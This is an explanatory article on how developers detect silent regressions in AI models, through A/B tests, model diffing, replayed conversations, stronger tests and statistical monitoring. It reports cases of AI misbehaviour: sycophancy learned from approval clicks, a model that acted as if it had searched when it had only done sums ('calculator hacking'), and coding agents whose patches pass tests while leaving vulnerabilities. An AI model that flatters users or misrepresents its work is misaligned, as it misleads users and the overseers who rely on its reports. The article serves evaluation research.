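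The strongest support for the update came from an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the test was hardly an independent check, because the update had trained the model on thumbs-up clicks and the test counted them too. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Choosing the best-liked of several candidates further favoured a model that pleased people. The averages could also hide strong objections, since a version that 60% of users mildly preferred would win a count of preferences even if the other 40% found it unbearable.

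Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. The difference matters because a team that has named the problem can write a test for it in days, but engineers can't measure a complaint that the model seems "slightly off".

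OpenAI's managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and they launched the update. Lambert is fairly sympathetic, because odd-seeming models are common in development, it is hard to work out what is wrong with them, and researchers have learned to trust measurements over gut feelings. The testers were right this time, but without a record of how often they object to models that turn out fine, it is hard to say how much weight their doubts deserved. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

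The rollback fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. In March, company leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If each update is only slightly more flattering than the last, comparing it with the previous version will show only a small change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

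### Where the goblins came from

The second case did far less harm, and OpenAI traced its cause much more precisely. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming, since a creature in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong and a single "little goblin" can be charming.

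With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and the company investigated again. Staff first divided the traffic by the personality that users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. But the playful prompt alone might have produced that difference, so the figures didn't yet show that training was the cause.

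The investigators next used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning. They looked at how each reward signal scored responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses to the same task that didn't, so that the task's subject couldn't explain a difference in scores. The signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

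This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the ones elsewhere. The investigators therefore tracked how often goblins appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt went from 1% to 5%, for example, a matching rise without it might be from 0.02% to 0.1%, which few users would notice.

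OpenAI thinks the habit then fed on itself. The reward made playful responses more common, and some of these contained goblins. The company reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned from its own goblins and produced more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

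OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblin mentions.

### Why a habit spreads beyond its prompt

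OpenAI's evidence is a set of correlations that fit together well, but it doesn't include an experiment that would settle the matter by training the same model again without the reward. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on small open models. They fine-tuned each model to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others.

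How far the habit spread depended on the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, so training under a prompt close to that default changes its behaviour everywhere. Before training, they used the model's internal activations to measure how close each prompt was to the default. Across four behaviours, habits trained under prompts further from the default tended to spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model. Under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

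This makes the OpenAI case a little more puzzling, because the Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor and so might be expected to confine the habit to that personality. The reuse of outputs could partly explain the spread, since it would put goblins into training examples unrelated to the Nerdy personality. But it can't fully explain it if the rate was already rising in both conditions during reinforcement learning. The small models also learned from direct examples, while OpenAI's learned from rewards, and habits may spread differently in the two kinds of training.

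Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain a habit. They added a penalty to the training objective $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $s$ is the default prompt and $x$ is a user's message. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, so the penalty grows as the model's default behaviour changes. With this penalty, goblins appeared in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but in only 4.5% without that prompt. A developer could use the penalty when training a personality that users choose from a menu. It wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because OpenAI intended that update to change the default behaviour.

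### Counting goblins and measuring flattery

Once a researcher suspected "goblin", a text search could count it in every past conversation and under every personality, but flattery has no such marker. "This has potential" is a fair reply to some business plans and flattery for others, so a sycophancy test needs a test oracle that can tell the two apart. One solution is to ask only questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues, who included sycophancy among their four behaviours, counted how often a model confirmed a user's incorrect solution to a problem. This kind of test is easy to run at every launch, but it would miss a model that validates someone's anger or encourages them to quit their job.

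In both cases, somebody first had to suspect the right thing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks written by people can only test for risks people have already thought of. Programmers use a "diff", a list of the lines that changed between two versions of a program, to deal with a related problem. Several groups have tried to build an equivalent for models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal representations, while other methods need only the models' outputs.

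*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-tested method for finding differences between two models without specifying in advance what to look for. The method groups prompts by subject and has both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then scores how well new answers match that description, without being told which model wrote each one. The method keeps a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a statistical correction for the number of descriptions tried.

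To test this, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas, four times each. Every run produced at least one description that matched the hidden persona, even though the prompts came from groups about other traits. One match among as many as 35 descriptions is an easy standard to meet, but on average 65% of the groups produced a match, so a reader would probably have noticed the pattern. A persona that affects most answers is also easier to detect than a quirk that appears in one answer out of a thousand.

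The method also found side effects that its designers hadn't planted. They edited ten facts in a Llama model, some about places such as Albania's capital, and a standard yes-or-no personality benchmark showed almost no change. Comparing full answers showed that the edited model drifted into Soviet and Albanian politics on unrelated questions and more often justified harm or deception. When they examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, the method produced no accepted descriptions on personality prompts. On prompts that asked for facts about people and other entities, it found a mild loss of quality. The lack of findings on personality prompts is reassuring about false alarms, but it also means that what the method can find depends on the prompts.

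Real product updates contain undocumented changes of this kind. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from real users. Their tools reported more structured formatting in the newer version. A direct count confirmed this, with tables appearing in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The same tools failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. That assumption never appeared in its answers to the test prompts.

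An agent that writes its own prompts might do better, and Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one. It rarely reported differences when both models were the same, and it found a tic much like the goblins. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession. But the agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender, and reported shorter answers and plainer formatting instead. Google DeepMind attributes this to the many other changes the test model had picked up in training. Commercial updates also change many things at once, so the agent could miss important changes in them too.

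### Replaying real conversations

The most reliable source of realistic prompts is what people have already typed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. This let them search the new replies for problems they hadn't seen before and count those they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, they committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what happened after release.

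When a rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing sets of difficult prompts. But over all 20 categories, the replays' predictions were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

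Williams and colleagues also found that an automated search of the replays would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. That is the only new misbehaviour they know of from the period, so the finding is little evidence of how many others such a search would catch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

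A related approach looks at users' reactions after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out what had gone wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. Flattery is hard to catch this way because it tends to improve the user's mood.

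None of these groups tested its method on the GPT-4o update. A comparison of the March and April versions would probably have shown more praise and agreement, since both were obvious to users within two days. But OpenAI had set out to change the model's personality, and its A/B test showed that people liked the result, so it could easily have taken a finding like "the new version is more encouraging" as good news.

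## Why do unit tests keep passing?

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but the personal assistant that Wu studied had 4,286 unit tests, and they kept passing through most of its silent failures. This is partly because unit tests were designed for ordinary functions, and a language model behaves differently.

A unit test for an airline's refund code might call a function with a $700 fare and a $14 fee and check that it returns $686. The test relies on three assumptions: a fixed input can represent the cases that matter, that input has one correct output, and the function returns the same output every time.

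A language model's input is the whole prompt, including the conversation so far, so tests can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. Claude Code's caching bug, for example, appeared only after an hour's break followed by several more turns. A prompt can also have many correct outputs. "Your refund is on its way" and "We've returned 686 dollars to your card" may both be fine, so a test that requires exact wording would reject good answers. An engineer might instead check that the message contains the word "refund" and the right amount, but a message confirming a refund that was never issued would also pass. Outputs also vary between runs, so one pass shows only that the model succeeded once.

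Replacing the model with a canned reply during testing solves all three problems. The tests become repeatable and can find faults in the harness, but they no longer test the model.

### The arithmetic of a strict gate

Software teams often use a release gate, which blocks a new version if any test fails. Suppose a gate has 200 prompts, the model passes each one 99% of the time, and the results are independent. The chance that all 200 pass is

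$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

so the gate would block a perfectly healthy version 87% of the time. Engineers can't work with that many false alarms, so they loosen the threshold. The table compares the strict gate with one that allows up to five failures.

| Pass rate on each prompt | Chance of clearing the strict gate | Chance of clearing the looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 98% |
| 98% | 2% | 79% |
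| 96% | 0.03% | 19% |

The looser gate rarely blocks a healthy version and usually stops one that fails four times as often. But a version that fails twice as often still gets through 79% of the time. The total also doesn't show which prompts failed. If the model starts failing every time on the only prompt about refunds to an expired card, that counts as only one of the five permitted failures.

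### Code that passes and stays vulnerable

Unit tests ought to work better when the model's output is code, because a test can run it. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for silent failures in this setting in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses for one or more agents. Some tasks involved writing a secure version of insecure code, and others involved repairing a known vulnerability in an open-source project. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The runs produced 1,030 usable traces.

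Each patch (a proposed change to the code) went through four levels of checks. The first two checked whether the code parsed and whether it passed the available functional tests. At the third, a program called Bandit searched for known dangerous patterns. The fourth scored how easily an attacker might exploit the code, based partly on whether outside input appeared alongside a risky operation. Of the 252 patches that passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the others, manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures.

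In one task, a program built a shell command from outside input, which let attackers run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

| Type of failure | Cases | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | Left out a necessary protection, often by keeping a dangerous call |
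| Introduction | 52 | Added a vulnerability that wasn't in the original code |
| Inadequacy | 36 | Added a protection that an attacker could get around |

The inadequate protections had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7 out of 100, against 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. They may also mislead a human reviewer, who sees a defence and assumes the problem is solved. Four of the frameworks divided the work among several agents, usually including a reviewer, but the reviewers rarely noticed the security flaw. Different frameworks also tended to fail in the same way. On 26 tasks, at least three of them left the same type of weakness, and these account for 107 of the 170 cases. The shared model may be the reason, but the frameworks also had the same tasks and similar prompts, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

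The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but this isn't a general failure rate for coding agents. Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and they looked only for security flaws. Newer models may do better. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, a later study of vulnerability repair with several models, flagged 331 candidates in 3,684 valid traces (9%). The seven-framework study flagged 24% at the same stage.

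### How much passing code is wrong?

Most of the wider evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and the benchmark scores its patch with tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. Those tests may not catch mistakes that the developers didn't make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where the patch had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Agents' patches left out the conversion and still passed in 25 cases, although they would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number.

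Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and looking for tests that would reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined each passing run separately. An auditing agent compared the code with the task's instructions and wrote tests for requirements the code seemed to violate. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent then checked that the instructions required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing runs by recent models, 34.4% failed at least one such test. In one of these runs, the official test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. The model's code cut the end off the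 first file, which made it shorter but unreadable.

The rate varied from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers had screened, to 53.6% on a benchmark with only 28 passing runs. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote new tests to avoid this weakness. Yu and colleagues found a much higher rate on SWE-bench Verified, 19.8%. Yao and colleagues tested a newer model there, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the stronger tests may also have rejected valid code. When Yao and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS method to three other benchmarks, their audit agreed with only about half of its rejections.

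It is often hard to tell whether an unusual patch is wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one generated test. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people then inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the problem description didn't specify what the code should do.

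Project maintainers judge a patch by more than whether it passes the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would accept them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). It also included human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude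 Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

An agent that misunderstands a problem may write code and tests that share the misunderstanding. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed AI-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 33.0% of GPT-4o's. After the models revised their code using the results of the AI-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Some tests can't detect the fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that agents wrote for slow code and maintainers accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code.

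Stricter tests aren't always better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. Others have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so correct code fails. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

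### Checking how answers relate

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a correct answer by comparing the answers to related questions. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998. A tester may not know the sine of 1, for example, but knows that it must equal the sine of $\pi - 1$. If a program gives different values for the two, beyond a small rounding error, it has a fault. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation for a program $f$ as

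$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. For a paraphrase, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is "the two inputs mean the same" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is "the two outputs are equal".

Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant, "I cancelled 20 hours after booking. Can I get a full refund?" A tester could change the question in several ways.

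| Change to the question | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | Same decision |
| Add a sentence about the weather at home | Same decision |
| Change "20 hours" to "10 hours" | A decision at least as generous |

If the assistant says yes to the original and no to the reworded version, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the airline's policy. (The third relation assumes that cancelling sooner never hurts the customer.) An engineer can apply the same relations to thousands of real questions that have no labelled answers.

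Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. In one failed test, GPT-4 was asked whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that the description wasn't enough to tell, but after a paraphrase it answered yes. A test that checked only the answer to the original wording would have passed.

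But when Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms arose because it is hard to change a sentence without changing its meaning. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) includes the rule that swapping in a synonym shouldn't change a sentence's sentiment, but even this simple relation depends on how close the synonym is. Random variation can also make two answers differ, although Cho and colleagues didn't find this to be a major problem.

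Metamorphic testing can't catch a consistent mistake. If the assistant wrongly refuses the refund however the customer words the question, every relation in the table holds.

### Rules, repeated runs and old failures

A property check applies a rule that every output must satisfy, whatever the input. An airline could require that a refund never exceeds the fare, or that a message confirming a refund has a matching row in the database. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses consistency checks of this kind on tool results that arrive without an error. Property checks are easy to run on real traffic, but an output can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. For example, if a customer is due a refund of 686 dollars and gets 600, the check still passes because the refund doesn't exceed the fare.

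Even a very general rule can reject many bad outputs. Wu and colleagues describe a tool that checks automatically generated patches only for crashes and misuse of memory. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as incorrect. But when engineers added the check to a repair system, the system correctly fixed only one more bug than before, because rejecting bad patches doesn't produce good ones. The check also flagged a valid patch that exposed an older, unrelated fault.

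The usual response to nondeterminism is to run each prompt several times and require a minimum number of passes. Suppose the airline runs each of its 200 prompts ten times and requires at least eight passes on every prompt. A model that passes each prompt 99% of the time clears the whole gate 98% of the time, compared with 13% for single runs. If its pass rate on one prompt drops to 50%, that prompt fails the requirement 95% of the time. The looser gate described earlier would probably have counted that failure in its total and still passed the model.

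Repeating each test ten times takes 2,000 runs instead of 200, and it still misses smaller declines. A prompt whose pass rate has dropped to 80% will meet the requirement 68% of the time. Repetition also doesn't catch a wrong answer that the grader accepts, since the model can pass all ten runs with that same answer.

Teams can also turn each failure they find into a new test, as Anthropic did when it added a check for unexpected characters. Yao and colleagues tested this approach with a cheaper version of their audit, which examined a few randomly chosen runs of each task and applied any test that exposed a fault to the task's other runs. On three benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty runs the full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost. Tests that SWE-ABS wrote in advance, without seeing the runs, found 9.9%.

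These tests worked well on further examples of the same mistake but rarely on different ones, so tests built from past failures are unlikely to catch a new kind. The cheaper audit was less accurate than the full audit, which agreed with only about half of its rejections, mainly because some instructions were ambiguous. A test that was fair for one run could then penalise another agent for reading the instructions differently.

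### Proof checkers and faulty answer keys

Mathematical proofs can be checked without test examples. In the programming language Lean, someone can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, however confusing the proof is and whoever wrote it. This is useful for proofs written by AI, because the checker will catch a mistake even in a long and fluent argument. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions several open problems that AI agents have recently solved, including the "dying percolation conjecture", whose proof has a Lean version.

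Lean checks the theorem as written, so a person must still confirm that it is the theorem they meant. A small slip can change the meaning. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes "some even number" instead of "every even number", then 4 = 2 + 2 is a complete proof. Other differences are harder to see. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 minus 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean the same thing. Reading a theorem's statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading its proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject.

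Most fields have no proof checker, so evaluators rely on reference answers, which can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues asked experts for 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with answers that would be hard to guess. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several wrong. The experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle mistakes. After they corrected these, the model's answers were right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

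*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. In most of them, they focused on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading program. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the grading program compared how they were written and gave the model no credit.

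Both groups mainly looked for correct answers that graders had marked wrong. The opposite error is harder to find, because an answer that matches a faulty reference gets full marks, so nobody has a reason to check it. The experts' numerical answers were hard to match by accident, but a model could match a wrong one by making the same mistake as the expert, for instance if both relied on the same flawed formula in a published paper.

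## How much testing does it take to notice a small or unannounced change?

An evaluation with too few questions can miss a real decline, even if its answer key is reliable. Suppose an airline's assistant answers 70% of 200 difficult questions correctly before an update and 67% afterwards. That is a difference of six answers, and an unchanged version's score could easily differ by as much between two sets of 200 questions.

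Testers first have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. The significance level, usually set at 5%, is the probability that a test reports a difference when none exists. Statistical power, with a usual target of 80%, is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. A test with low power will often show "no significant difference" after an update that made the system worse.

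### From a gap to a number of questions

Suppose both versions answer the same $N$ questions. For each question, the developers subtract the old version's score from the new one's, which gives −1 if the answer became wrong, 1 if it became right, and 0 otherwise. Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation of these differences and $\delta$ the size of the true average difference. The measured average difference varies from one test to the next with a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt{N}$.

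If the two versions are equally good, the average lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so the developers put their threshold there. For a real gap to cross that threshold 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Solving for $N$ gives the number of questions, with $z_{\text{sig}} = 1.96$ and $z_{\text{power}} = 0.84$:

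$$N = \left(\frac{(z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, also gives the variance to use when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the versions have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their results have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

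When each version answers its own random sample of questions, $\rho$ is zero. For a fall from 70% to 67%, the variance is 0.431 and the formula gives about 3,760 questions per version.

Testing both versions on the same questions requires fewer questions, because two versions of a model tend to get the same ones wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5, the variance drops to 0.216 and about 1,880 shared questions are enough. In a typical test of that size, about 232 answers would go from right to wrong and 175 from wrong to right. The developers would have to detect the decline from the difference between those two counts.

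A smaller test of 500 questions, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would detect this fall only about 30% of the time, even with the same correlation. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly 7,400 questions, about four times as many as this one needs.

Many published rankings don't meet this standard. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering every pair of five small open models on four benchmarks. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none of the 23 gaps above 5 points. The models are old, but the calculation doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

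A large benchmark helps less than its size suggests if its questions aren't independent. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that it could not resolve 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten. The number of unresolved gaps rose to 6 after a correction for the possibility that one model is consistently stronger on a subject. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, which would take only 432 independent questions to detect. But their gap came largely from particular subjects, so the correction raised the number of questions needed to 13,621.

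Two models may still differ in quality when the gap between their scores is too small for a benchmark to resolve, because a benchmark of that size would often miss a real gap that large.

### A fault in one request out of 125

Suppose a fault hits 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, and accuracy on those requests falls from 80% to 40%. The effect on those users is severe, but average accuracy falls by only 0.32 points, to 79.68%. Detecting that drop takes about 247,000 independent questions per version. Asking both versions the same questions would halve the number if their results had a correlation of 0.5, but that is still far more than most teams could run and grade.

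Engineers who suspected the misconfigured servers could send their test questions directly to them and look for a 40-point drop. The table shows how quickly the amount of testing needed falls as a larger share of the questions reaches the faulty servers.

| Share of test questions that hit the fault | Fall in average accuracy | Questions needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32 points | 247,000 |
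| 10% | 4 points | 1,680 |
| 100% | 40 points | 20 |

The number of questions needed to notice a change is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the share of questions it affects, so 20 questions in the affected area are more useful than 200,000 spread over everything. The formula is only a rough guide for a sample as small as 20.

Even when engineers don't suspect a particular cause, they can divide their results by server, platform or subject and check each group separately. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on a dataset of chatbot answers in six topics, each graded on five qualities such as helpfulness. Li simulated a mild decline in one quality within one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected it, even when an expensive LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each combination of topic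 and quality could detect it on the same budget.

Dividing the results into 30 separate tests creates 30 chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each test, which roughly doubles the number of questions each one needs. Dividing the results is therefore worthwhile when a fault is concentrated in one group, but not when it affects all groups equally.

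The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked them about unrelated behaviour, such as whether they would seek more resources than a task needed. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't move, even though two had clearly shifted. The main experiments used new questions for those two and a standard set of harmful requests.

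Kaplan first measured how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Every model answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On the resource-seeking questions, this null test gave a significant difference in 2 of 40 cases, which is what a 5% significance level should produce. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the grader, so more questions would improve precision more than a better grader. With 30 questions in six phrasings each, the test could detect a change of about 3 points when the model was in its normal reasoning mode. With reasoning off, its answers varied more, and the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points.

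The copy trained on 75% harmful advice was only 1.2 points worse on these questions than a copy trained entirely on good advice, well within the noise. Kaplan would have needed about 210 questions to detect a true difference that small, and even then he would have concluded that the harmful training had done almost nothing. With reasoning switched off, the same copy was 30 points worse, which was easy to detect with the original 30 questions. This result comes from one small model that he damaged on purpose, but operators do reduce reasoning to save time and money, so a test in only one mode may not cover the mode users get.

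### Why checking every day causes false alarms

The sample-size formula assumes that developers collect all their data and then test it once. A team that monitors a product wants to look every day. If nothing is wrong and each day's test uses fresh data with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

Retesting the accumulated data as each day's results are added causes the same kind of problem. The running result fluctuates by chance, so a team that checks often enough will eventually see it cross the threshold even if nothing has changed. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the ordinary p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) requires a sample size fixed in advance, so checking the data early invalidates it.

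Li evaluated a common monitoring method that reruns an ordinary test on the most recent scores after every new observation. On streams where the scores didn't change, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time in one dataset and 67% in another. Some of its apparent successes were also false alarms. In the first dataset, it went off before the change in 16 of 60 runs.

Sequential tests allow people to look as often as they like. One way to build them uses e-values, which are easiest to understand as bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the airline's assistant normally passes 90% of its checks, and the engineers worry that this has fallen to 80%. They start with an imaginary stake of 1. After each pass they multiply it by $0.8/0.9$, or about 0.89, and after each failure by $0.2/0.1 = 2$. If the assistant still passes 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

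$$0.9 \times \frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.2}{0.1} = 1$$

so the engineers can't expect to make money. If the pass rate really has fallen to 80%, failures come twice as often and the stake tends to grow.

The running total $E_n$ after $n$ checks is an e-process. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the central fact about it, which is that its expected value is at most 1 whenever the engineers choose to stop, as long as nothing has changed. It follows that

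$$P\left(E_n \geq \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \leq \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the engineers raise the alarm when their stake has grown to 20 times its starting value. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of multiplying a stake that much, whenever they choose to stop. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the 5% limit on false alarms holds under any monitoring schedule. If the monitor runs for a limited period, the false-alarm rate is below that limit.

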